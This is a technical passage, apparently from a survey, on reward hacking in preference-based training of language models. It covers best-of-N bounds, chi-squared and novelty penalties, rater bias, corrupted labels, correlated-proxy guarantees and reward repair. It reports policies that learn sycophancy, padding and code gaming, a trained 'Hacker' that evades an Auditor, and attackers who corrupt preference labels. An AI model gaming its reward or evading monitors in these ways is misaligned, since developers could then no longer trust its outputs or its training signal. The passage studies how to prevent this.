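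The result of the multiplication also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which comparisons do not determine. If a flagged response had a reward of −2 and the Auditor gave it a probability of 0.1, its new reward at $\gamma=2$ would be −0.02, so the Auditor would raise its reward instead of lowering it. The method therefore needs rewards that are always positive.

An Auditor trained on sycophancy or on excessive length detected the other fairly well, but transfer to or from code gaming was only slightly better than chance. The Hacker's behaviour transferred more easily, and training it on code gaming alone raised sycophancy from 36% to 59% in one model. The Auditor is least suited to detecting exploits that resemble the preferred responses, including those that come from faults in the preference data.

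### Guarantees and labels

Maximin training has guarantees against every comparator that the data cover, including protection from exploits that nobody has found. These guarantees require that the true reward or preference function lie in the plausible set and that training solve the game. None of the three attack methods has a comparable theorem. An attack that fails after retraining shows only that one search with one budget found no exploit.

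But attack training can change a ranking that the comparisons support. In the A/B/C example, PET could bring C down only to a tie with A. If an attacker found C and developers added two pairs in which C loses to A, the maximum-likelihood reward of C would fall from the model's ceiling to 0.44, and A's would be 0.88. A would then rank first without any pessimism in the objective. The same two pairs would also put C below A if C were actually the best response.

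### Why alternating training may not settle

Xu and colleagues call instability the main difficulty of adversarial training. The policy is aiming at a target that moves whenever it makes progress. Let $d$ measure how far the policy leans towards long answers and $v$ the reward model's weight on length, and suppose that length adds $dv$ to the policy's score. With step size $\alpha$, simultaneous updates are

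$$d\leftarrow d+\alpha v,\qquad v\leftarrow v-\alpha d.$$

The equilibrium is $d=v=0$, but every step multiplies $d^2+v^2$ by $1+\alpha^2$, so training moves away from the equilibrium. The policy writes longer answers while the reward model rewards length. The reward model then starts to penalise length, the policy writes shorter answers, and the swings grow. With $\alpha=0.1$, the swings are about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps.

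When $\alpha$ and $\mu$ are both small, a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}d^2$ on the policy makes the swings shrink if $\mu$ is larger than $\alpha$. The KL penalty has this effect. The penalty for fitting the comparisons poorly can also restrain $v$, but only if the comparisons contain evidence about length. Where they contain none, the adversary has the most freedom and the data don't stop the cycle. Shrinking the swings is therefore a reason to keep a KL penalty, independent of how accurate the reward model is.

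PET avoids these cycles because best-of-$n$ sampling adjusts immediately to each new reward model, but it can still oscillate around a tie. In the A/B/C example, C's score falls when C is ahead of A and rises when it is behind, so with a fixed step size the final ranking can depend on when training stops. P3O's moving average keeps the opponent from changing abruptly. Adv-RM keeps the examples it found in earlier rounds, so a retrained reward model still learns from them.

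Beigi and colleagues use several such techniques. They store up to 1,000 past exploits that were hard for the Auditor to detect, train the Hacker against a slowly changing average of past Auditors, and, after a warm-up period, update the Auditor only when the Hacker is evading it. Reducing the store to 250 exploits raised code gaming in the final policy from 18.4% to 25.0%, and omitting the warm-up raised it to 25.5%.

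## Pessimism when choosing among sampled responses

Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy on it, by sampling $N$ responses from the reference policy and returning the one that scores highest. This method, called best-of-$N$ sampling, still optimises the reward model's score, and it led to overoptimisation in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

### Five samples or five hundred

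In the A/B/C example, the reference policy produces A 49% of the time, B 50% and C 1%. The proxy reward ranks C first and B last, although C is actually the worst. Best-of-$N$ returns C whenever C is among the samples, and returns B only when every sample is B.

| $N$ | Probability of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.02 | 0.74 |
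| 16 | 15% | 1.46 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.48 | −0.23 |
| 512 | 99% | 4.98 | −0.84 |

Five samples include a response other than B 97% of the time, and that response is usually A. Further samples add little benefit and mostly increase the chance of drawing C.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact policy for the case where no two responses have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

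$$\pi_N(y)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N.$$

For the top-scoring response, with reference probability $q$, this probability equals $1-(1-q)^N$, which never exceeds $Nq$ and is close to it when $Nq$ is small. It depends on the score's rank, not its size. C would do the same damage with a proxy reward of 0.9 as with 5, whereas under a KL penalty its probability would depend exponentially on the score.

### Why a small KL divergence is little protection

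Rank all responses by score, and let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's probability at or below a given response. If every response is individually very rare, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single sample. For the best of $N$ it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N=100$ this is 3.6. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers quoted it as exact. With two equally likely responses, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, however large $N$ is. In the A/B/C example, the true divergence is 2.5 at $N=100$. The formula is accurate when repeated responses are unlikely, as is usual for long answers from a language model.

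Best-of-$N$ can often return a rare overrated response even at a modest-sounding divergence of 3.6, which PPO runs often exceed. The bound on the divergence grows with the logarithm of $N$, while the chance of returning such a response grows in proportion to $N$. Suppose that one response in 100 is bad but outscores every good one. Best-of-100 returns such a response 63% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is like this, best-of-1,000 returns one just as often, though its bound is only 2.3 higher.

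The coverage coefficient measures the danger better than the KL divergence does. It is at most $N$, and for individually rare responses it is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about 50 for $N=100$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the selected responses can then be about seven times the root-mean-square error on ordinary ones. Beirami and colleagues value a small KL divergence as a sign that the model has kept its existing abilities, and it can indicate this even when the reward model selects poor responses.

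### How coverage and reward error limit best-of-N

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a theory of selecting a response to a single prompt. It assumes that the true reward lies between 0 and $R$, and defines $\varepsilon$ as the root-mean-square error of the proxy reward on the reference policy's responses. An algorithm may draw samples and see their proxy scores and probabilities, but it never sees their true rewards.

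For any comparator policy $\pi$ with coverage coefficient $C^\pi$, and once $N$ is larger than about $C^\pi$, best-of-$N$ has a suboptimality gap of at most order

$$\frac{R\,C^\pi\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term covers the risk that the sample contains nothing as good as the comparator's responses. An algorithm could imitate the comparator by accepting samples with probability proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Up to a logarithmic factor, $N$ samples are enough, except for responses that are more than $N$ times as likely under the comparator as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Those make up at most a share $C^\pi/N$ of the comparator's output, so missing them reduces the expected reward by at most $RC^\pi/N$. Best-of-$N$ achieves at least as high a proxy reward as this imitation, since it returns the highest-scoring response in the same sample. The second term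 is the possible overestimate, which follows from the coverage coefficient being at most $N$.

More samples shrink the first term and enlarge the second. At the best $N$, the gap shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ as the reward model improves. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$N$ cannot do better in general, even if developers know the ideal $N$. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$, which shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Best-of-$N$ falls short of what might be possible because $N$ has to control both how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the scores.

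However, best-of-$N$ matches the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor when the largest ratio of the comparator's probabilities to the reference policy's is small. On a task with right and wrong answers, the ideal comparator samples only correct responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy. Its largest ratio then equals its average ratio, so best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ should be hard to beat.

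### Selection by rejection sampling

To separate the two roles of $N$, Huang and colleagues sample from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty of weight $\beta$. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $w(y)=\max\{0,(\hat r(y)-\lambda)/\beta\}$.

The algorithm first draws $N$ responses and finds the $\lambda$ for which their average multiplier is 1, which takes little more than sorting the scores. It then goes through a batch of samples and accepts each with probability $w(y)/M$, where $M=(R-\lambda)/\beta$ is the largest multiplier any response could have. It returns the first response it accepts.

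In the A/B/C example with $\beta=0.5$ and a maximum score of 5, the multipliers are about 10 for C, 1.8 for A and 0.07 for B. The algorithm accepts every draw of C and 18% of draws of A, and it needs about ten draws on average. It returns A 86% of the time and C 10%, for a true reward of 0.65. That is below the 0.74 of best-of-5, but it stays at 0.65 however many samples are available. The result depends heavily on $\beta$, since at $\beta=0.05$ the algorithm would return C 83% of the time.

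Once $N$ exceeds about $R/\beta$, up to a logarithmic factor, the gap against any comparator has the same bound as with a chi-squared penalty in training, $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon+\beta\,C^\pi+\varepsilon^2/\beta$ up to constants. This bound does not depend on $N$, so extra computation cannot weaken the guarantee. Actual performance can still fall as $N$ grows if it starts out better than the bound. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^\pi}$, the gap matches the limit for all algorithms up to a constant, but developers rarely know $\varepsilon$ or $C^\pi$.

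For example, if $R=1$, $C^\pi=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound for best-of-$N$ is lowest, at 0.09, with about 3,400 samples. At a million samples it reaches 1, the whole range of rewards. The chi-squared bound is 0.03 and requires about 10,000 samples. The same rejection sampling with a KL penalty would need about $e^{R/\beta}$ draws instead of $R/\beta$, which is impractical for small $\beta$.

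### Experiments with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per prompt with several small open models and ran both methods on random subsets. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unaided model. Best-of-$N$ and the pessimistic method each had 8,192 samples to choose from. The weak reward model has 1.4 billion parameters and the strong one 8 billion. MATH problems are harder than the school mathematics in GSM8K.

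| Model and task | Weak: best-of-$N$ | Weak: pessimistic | Strong: best-of-$N$ | Strong: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.3 | +3.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | −20.1 | +10.3 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-$N$ often did worse than a single sample, and pessimism prevented this. With the strong reward model, best-of-$N$ did not overoptimise on some tasks, and pessimism could reduce performance. On GSM8K with Mistral, the difference of 10 points is several times the standard errors. For one GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues examined, the strong reward model's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so more samples could only help.

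The comparison is also biased towards pessimism, because the pessimistic method's results use the best $\beta$ for each case, while best-of-$N$ used a fixed $N$. With a well-tuned $N$, the two methods performed about equally. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which all have right and wrong answers and so fall under the exception in their theory. Their small test on open-ended questions was too noisy to show whether either method was better.

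### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Chi-squared selection limits how much more likely any response can become, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead subtracts a penalty from each response's score. This reverses an exploration technique from reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a "curiosity" bonus for reaching states where a predictor makes large errors.

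They take the internal features $T(x,y)$ that the reward model computes in its early layers and train a small second network $P(x,y)$ to predict them. The training data are ordinary responses from the language model, with no labels. The predictor learns to be accurate on typical responses, so a large error suggests an unusual one. Selection then uses

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2,$$

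after putting both parts on a common scale. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

The predictor can be too accurate. Networks that copied the reward model's architecture halved the prediction error but selected responses slightly less accurately, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. Predicting the features of a random network, a common choice in exploration, hardly helped. With the best penalty weight, accuracy at $N=512$ was 81.0% using the reward model's features and 74.9% using random ones.

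Yu and colleagues sampled from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N=512$.

| Task | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

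The penalty removed most, but not all, of the decline on GSM8K, although the paper states that accuracy rose throughout. On the two harder tasks, the best rule was to ignore the reward model and return the most familiar response. This result is better evidence of how bad the reward model was on those tasks than of how well pessimism corrects a useful score.

Formatting may account for part of the gain. The prompt asked for the final answer in a set format. In one example, a wordy, wrong answer that ignored this format ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, and that the penalty filters out those that present it wrongly. This filtering is useful, but a simple format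 check might do much of it.

### What the proof assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that their method helps in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward is a linear function of a few familiar directions. The proxy reward agrees with it there but also gives weight to unfamiliar directions, which have no effect on true quality. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true reward and $b$ that of the spurious part, and let $m_N\approx\sqrt{2\log N}$ be the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. Then

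$$\text{best possible}=s\,m_N,\qquad \text{best-of-}N=\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+b^2/s^2}}\,m_N.$$

With a suitable penalty, the shortfall from the best possible choice stays below a constant independent of $N$. This constant is 0.80 when $s=b=1$, there is one unfamiliar direction, and the penalty measures it perfectly. At $N=100$, best-of-$N$ earns 1.77, while the penalised choice is guaranteed at least 1.71. At $N=1{,}000$, best-of-$N$ earns 2.29 and the guarantee is 2.44, and the difference keeps growing with $N$.

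In this setting, however, the true reward of best-of-$N$ rises with $N$ and remains a fixed fraction of what was possible, for the same reason that normal noise could not explain the falling gold scores. The theorem therefore does not cover the decline measured in the experiments.

Real reward models also violate the theory's main assumptions. They make errors on familiar responses, such as overrating length, which a novelty penalty does not correct. The theory also assumes that the predictor is trained on data with no unfamiliar component, while every candidate response has one, whereas in the experiments the same language model wrote both the training responses and the candidates. Most importantly, the theory assumes that unfamiliar features never make a response better, so the penalty can never reject a response that is better because it is novel.

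### Costs, and the good responses that selection loses

Applying pessimism when choosing among responses requires no policy training, so it works even when developers cannot change the policy's weights. They can also adjust $\beta$ or $\lambda$ without retraining. Chi-squared selection samples almost exactly from the intended policy, whereas χPO has to approximate a similar one with a neural network. The novelty penalty requires training one small predictor, on at most 5,000 examples in these experiments, and roughly doubles the computation needed for scoring.

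But selection requires many samples for every prompt, while a trained policy needs only one. If training takes as much compute as generating 100 million responses, selecting from 1,000 samples uses more compute in total after about 100,000 prompts. Selection can also only return responses that the reference policy sampled, which limits both the damage and the improvement.

The two methods lose different kinds of good responses. Chi-squared selection loses rare ones, even if the reward model rates them correctly. If the reference policy produces a correct solution to a problem once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-10,000 with an accurate reward model returns a correct solution 63% of the time. With a maximum multiplier of 10, chi-squared selection returns one 0.1% of the time.

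The novelty penalty can be small for a rare response if its features look ordinary, but it lowers the score of a response with an unexpected proof, an unfamiliar style or a correct answer in the wrong format. It also barely penalizes mistakes that the language model makes often, because the predictor was trained on many similar responses.

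## Errors that more comparisons would not remove

Some mistakes are common because the people comparing answers make them too. The guarantees for pessimism cover sampling error. They assume that people choose according to the true reward, apart from chance, and that the reward class contains the true reward. If either assumption fails, more comparisons make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

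### A well-tested preference for padding

Suppose that a prompt has a short answer, S, and a padded version of it, L. S is better by 0.5, but raters give length a bonus of 1 whatever the quality. They choose as if L were better by 0.5, so L wins 62% of comparisons. With S as the baseline, the typical one-sided 95% lower limit on L's lead is:

| Comparisons of S with L | Lower limit on L's lead | Pessimistic choice |
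|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.09 | S |
| 100 | 0.17 | L |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | L |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | L |

With fewer than about 43 comparisons, pessimism picks the better answer only because there is too little evidence to pick the worse one, L. With more comparisons, pessimism picks L, because even the plausible reward model least favourable to L ranks it higher.

The general proof for plausible sets breaks down because it needs the true reward $r^*$ to lie in the set. Here the set closes in on the reward that the raters apply, $r_h=r^*+b$, where $b$ is their shared bias. If $J_h$ is a policy's expected value under $r_h$, then

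$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J_h(\pi)-J_h(\hat\pi)\big]+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[b]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[b].$$

Pessimism bounds the bracketed term, and more comparisons tighten that bound. The difference between the other two terms is how much more the trained policy gains from the bias than the comparator does, and it does not depend on the number of comparisons. For S against L, this difference is $-0.5+1=0.5$. A bonus given equally to every answer would cancel out of it.

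Other forms of pessimism don't solve this either. The members of an ensemble all learn the same bonus, so they agree about L. If the reference policy gives S and L equally often, a divergence penalty reduces the shift towards L, but training still makes L more likely at every penalty weight, so the best choice would be not to train at all.

### Allowing for the bias

Developers could widen the plausible set until it contains the true reward. With the log-likelihood allowance of 3 used earlier for A, B and C, the set typically excludes the true reward after about 25 comparisons of S with L. Keeping the true reward in the set at 10,000 comparisons would require an allowance of about 1,225.

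A more direct approach is to include the bias in the model of how people choose. Suppose developers assume that the longer answer L's measured lead of 0.5 over S is its true lead plus a length bonus between 0 and 1. Comparisons of S with L cannot separate the two, so the lowest plausible true lead approaches $0.5-1=-0.5$, and the policy stays with S. This works, but developers have to get the limit of 1 from somewhere other than the comparisons. The policy will also reject every longer answer whose measured lead is below 1, including answers that are longer because they contain more useful information.

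It is hard to say what the limit should be for real data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers in one dataset averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. But this small average difference does not show how raters would treat two equally good answers of very different lengths. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that length systematically distorts human judgements and that raters also reward flattery and agreement.

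Attempts to remove the length bonus have caused other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a result in which balancing the data by length and separating length into its own score each weakened the link between reward and length. Both methods also lowered accuracy on human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older reward model favours wordy answers to school mathematics questions, while some of the newest models overcorrect and penalise them. Reward models also rely on several correlated cues, so suppressing one can leave the policy to exploit another.

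Replacing comparisons with a checklist of criteria doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the total weight. Longer answers met more of these criteria, and answers grew longer in training.

Expert raters may help more. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal work at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to judge it. The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time, and their scores on a detailed rubric matched it 54% of the time. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement among raters does not prove they are judging quality, because they may all rely on the same surface cues. Pairs with a known order are a partial check on this, as long as that order does not come from the same kind of judgement.

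### When the reward class leaves out the truth

Pessimism can lead to confident errors even when raters are unbiased. In the earlier two-trait example, comparisons among D (both traits), E (the first only) and F (neither, and worth zero) implied that G, with only the second trait, was slightly better than F. Suppose instead that the second trait is harmful on its own, and G is worth −1. With enough comparisons of D with E and of E with F, a model that simply adds the two traits' effects will put the lower limit on G's value above zero. The pessimistic policy then picks G, although F is better by 1.

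Developers can fix this by letting the traits interact in the reward model. None of the comparisons gives information about the interaction, so G's plausible reward can be very low, and a pessimistic policy avoids G. Allowing the interaction also widens the plausible set for everything else. A larger reward class does not correct rater bias, because the raters' own reward already fits their choices perfectly.

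The model of how people choose can also fail because raters differ from one another, as Liu and colleagues stress in their statistical survey. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives all raters one reward function. Suppose 70% of people value L above S by 1, and the other 30% value it below S by 3. L wins 53% of comparisons, and with enough of them the model fits a reward for L about 0.10 higher than for S. But L's average value across people is 0.2 lower than S's. If developers want to maximise average value, collecting more comparisons from this population will not correct the sign unless they model the two groups separately.

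### Corrupted labels

Some errors come from accidents or sabotage rather than a general tendency. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) model an attacker who can inspect the data and change up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records in any way, including the labels and the descriptions of what people compared.

Corrupting even a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels can be dangerous if the attacker concentrates on a few pairs. One per cent of 100,000 comparisons is 1,000 labels, enough to change every label for any pair with fewer than 1,000 comparisons. The error in a pair's win rate can be as large as $\varepsilon$ divided by the pair's share of the data, so pairs with less coverage are more vulnerable.

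The method has three steps. It begins with a trimmed likelihood, which fits the reward to the $1-\varepsilon$ of the records that it can explain best:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)n}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(\text{label}_i).$$

An algorithm alternates between fitting $\theta$ and discarding the least likely records. When the coverage is weak, the next step builds a plausible set of weights whose average log-likelihood is within

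$$\zeta=6\,\varepsilon H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{n}\log\frac{Hn}{\delta}$$

of the estimate's. Here $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory, $d$ the number of features and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure. More data shrink the second term but not the first. The last step finds a policy for the least favourable reward in this set, using an offline learning algorithm that itself tolerates corruption.

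With enough data, the remaining error depends on coverage. If the compared trajectories differ in every feature direction, the error is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$, the corrupted fraction of the data. If the data cover only the directions that matter for the target policy, the bound grows like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Mandal and colleagues improve this to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ by also limiting how far the target policy's average features point in poorly covered directions. At 1% corruption, these three rates are 0.01, 0.32 and 0.10 before constants. Halving the error means reducing the corruption by a factor of 2, 16 or 4, respectively.

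The bound with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ also includes a factor of $d^{3/2}$, which is about 262,000 for 4,096 features, so it is too loose to give a useful guarantee for a language model. Mandal and colleagues tested the approach only in a preliminary grid-world simulation. Developers must also supply $\varepsilon$, which they would rarely know.

Suppose that L truly beats S either 55% or 45% of the time, and that an attacker can change 5% of the labels. In both cases the attacker can make L win exactly half of the recorded comparisons, so no algorithm can tell the cases apart. The true rewards of L and S differ by 0.2, so any algorithm must lose at least 0.1 in one of the two cases, regardless of how much data it has.

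Rater bias fits this framework badly. Raters' preference for padding raises L's win rate from 38% to 62%, which is equivalent to changing about 24% of the labels. Trimming would increase the error, because the records that appear least likely, and so are removed, are the ones in which S won. Dropping 24% of the data would raise L's apparent win rate to about 82%. A wide enough plausible set might still contain the truth, but then pessimism would mostly keep the baseline.

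### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, starts with a proxy reward that is already wrong. Its definition of a proxy requires only a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

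Let $\hat z$ and $z^*$ be the proxy and true rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy can then be split as

$$\hat z=\rho z^*+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e,$$

where $e$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $z^*$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ can raise the average of $e$ to at most $\sqrt{C^\pi-1}$. Rearranging gives the paper's lower bound on true reward:

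$$\mathbb E_\pi[z^*]\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[\hat z]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{C^\pi-1}\Big).$$

The quantity $C^\pi-1$ is the chi-squared divergence, without the factor of one half used earlier. Training maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of the square root of this divergence, and the multiple should be larger when the correlation is weaker.

Unlike the confidence-set guarantees, this bound allows for a shared bias. Suppose the reference policy produces good and poor answers, each either short or long, in four equal groups. Only quality matters, but raters give length half as much weight as quality. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is then 0.89, however many comparisons the raters make. A policy that gives only good, long answers has a coefficient of 4. The bound guarantees that it improves by at least 0.63 standard deviations, and the true improvement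 is 1. For a policy that gives only long answers, regardless of quality, the bound and the true improvement are both zero. If a policy always gives a heavily padded answer that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 attempts, the bound is positive only when that answer's proxy score is more than about 14 standard deviations above average.

But the bound assumes that the proxy is broadly right about ordinary behaviour. In the example with only S and L, the correlation $\rho$ is −1, so the learned reward does not count as a proxy. Nobody can detect this from the comparisons alone, because calculating $\rho$ requires the true reward.

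For tasks with many steps, $C^\pi$ compares how often two policies reach each state and take each action there. This can differ greatly from comparing their choices one step at a time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. When a chatbot gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

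The experiments used five environments. In one, a traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, and optimising it leads self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that the other traffic moves faster. The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
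|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising visited states and actions clearly helped in the glucose and gridworld tasks. In the language-model test, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, chi-squared scored 0.13 higher than KL, whose results had a standard deviation of 0.27. Each result uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but developers could not observe the true reward in practice.

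### The worst reward with a given correlation

A later method turns this definition into a maximin objective. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train against the worst of them. They derive this worst value exactly. With $G=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat z]$ as the policy's gain in proxy reward, it is

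$$\rho\,G-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{C^\pi-1-G^2}.$$

The proxy accounts for $G^2$ of the policy's squared distance from the reference, and the adversary can exploit only the rest. For the policy that gives only good, long answers, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.63 to 0.71. The new guarantee is the exact minimum, so the bound in *Correlated Proxies* can never be higher. The newer objective can therefore lead to a better policy, but both guarantees are positive under the same condition, $G>\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C^\pi-1)}$, so it does not guarantee improvement for any policy that the older bound could not.

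A confidence set shrinks as comparisons accumulate and eventually excludes a true reward that disagrees with the raters. The correlation set stays the same size because $\rho$ is an assumption about how wrong the proxy may be, so it can keep the true reward when raters share a bias. Setting $\rho$ too low is safe for a policy that raises the proxy reward, since it only lowers the bound. Setting $\rho$ too high can invalidate the guarantee. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $\rho$. Their searches selected values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

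The set of candidate rewards can also contain implausible ones, since the adversary may place the error anywhere. A second version allows only weighted sums of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. This makes the worst-case reward easy to interpret, and its weights show which features make the policy vulnerable. This version's advantage declined in tests where the true reward depended on features missing from training.

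In the same five environments, the new methods had higher worst-case rewards than the earlier one and competitive true rewards. Part of the worst-case advantage is expected, because the new methods were trained to maximise that measure. Longer training of the network that estimates the policy's distance from the reference also improved the earlier method, so it explains some of the gap. In the language-model test, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

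### The policy's own samples without new labels

Developers can loosen these limits by collecting more evidence as the policy changes. But "online" training often means only that the policy generates new responses while the reward model stays fixed. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that even this can help. They prove that DPO needs data covering every possible policy, because its loss keeps the policy close to the reference only on the recorded responses. The trained policy can even give some probability to a response that the reference policy never produces, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite.

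Online reinforcement learning measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses, so it detects such a drift. If rewards never exceed $R$ in size, the trained policy's divergence is at most $2R/\beta$, and the data need to cover only policies within that limit. There can still be a great many of these. With $R=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 100, which includes even a policy that always gives the 100-token response from the earlier examples, since its divergence is 69.

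Song and colleagues also combine the two approaches by adding a KL penalty, measured on fresh unlabelled samples, to the DPO loss. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49.

The guarantee for online training still includes the reward model's error on ordinary responses. When S and L occur in equal shares, the raters' bias leaves a root-mean-square error of 0.5 even with unlimited comparisons, and sampling more responses from the policy does not reduce it.

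### Repairing a reward with targeted comparisons

New labels can do more, especially if developers collect them on the behaviour that the proxy currently rewards. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a reward function written by a person and learn a correction $g$ to add to it. In each round they train a policy on the corrected reward, ask for comparisons between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and refit $g$ to all the comparisons so far.

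The refitting discourages unnecessary changes. If the original proxy ranked a pair correctly, the loss penalises any correction to either behaviour. If it ranked the pair wrongly, the loss penalises corrections to the preferred behaviour, so $g$ mostly lowers the score of the other behaviour. These penalties fade over time in case the proxy's errors are not mainly overestimates.

According to a theorem, a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference policy. If it were worse, the comparisons would favour the reference, so the corrected reward would rank the reference higher and the policy would no longer be optimal for that reward. This argument requires noiseless labels that reflect true quality, comparisons of every relevant pair, and a correction that fits all the comparisons.

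In tests on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and gridworld tasks, the repaired rewards always produced better policies than the reference policy. After two updates, the method already beat every alternative except in traffic, where it matched learning a reward from scratch. It worked even when the reference policy was random. In the glucose task, though, optimising the final reward for longer eventually made the policy worse. The tests used three random seeds and simulated every label from the true reward, so they show how quickly accurate raters can repair a proxy but don't test biased raters.

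### When new labels repeat the bias

New comparisons help when the old ones were too few or did not include the kind of answer the policy now gives. A few dozen more comparisons between C and B would show that C's two wins were luck. Or suppose raters like extra length up to 300 words and dislike it beyond that, but all the original answers were shorter than that. A reward model may keep rewarding length, and the policy may start writing 1,000-word answers. New labels would correct this, because raters can see that such answers are bad. The policy would then settle near 300 words, but it would still pad its answers as much as the raters liked.

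Within that range, new labels from the same raters only repeat the error. L would still win 62% of its comparisons with S in every round. Using an AI system as the judge changes the source of the bias but may not remove it, because the reward then inherits that system's blind spots. Wang and colleagues describe how a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots rather than eliminating them.

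Labels from a process without the bias are far more useful. If careful checks of S and L followed true quality, S would win 62% of them, and about 43 checks would typically be enough to put the lower limit on its win rate above one half. Developers would have to analyse these checks separately, because adding them to 10,000 ordinary comparisons would lower L's win rate only from 62.2% to 62.1%.
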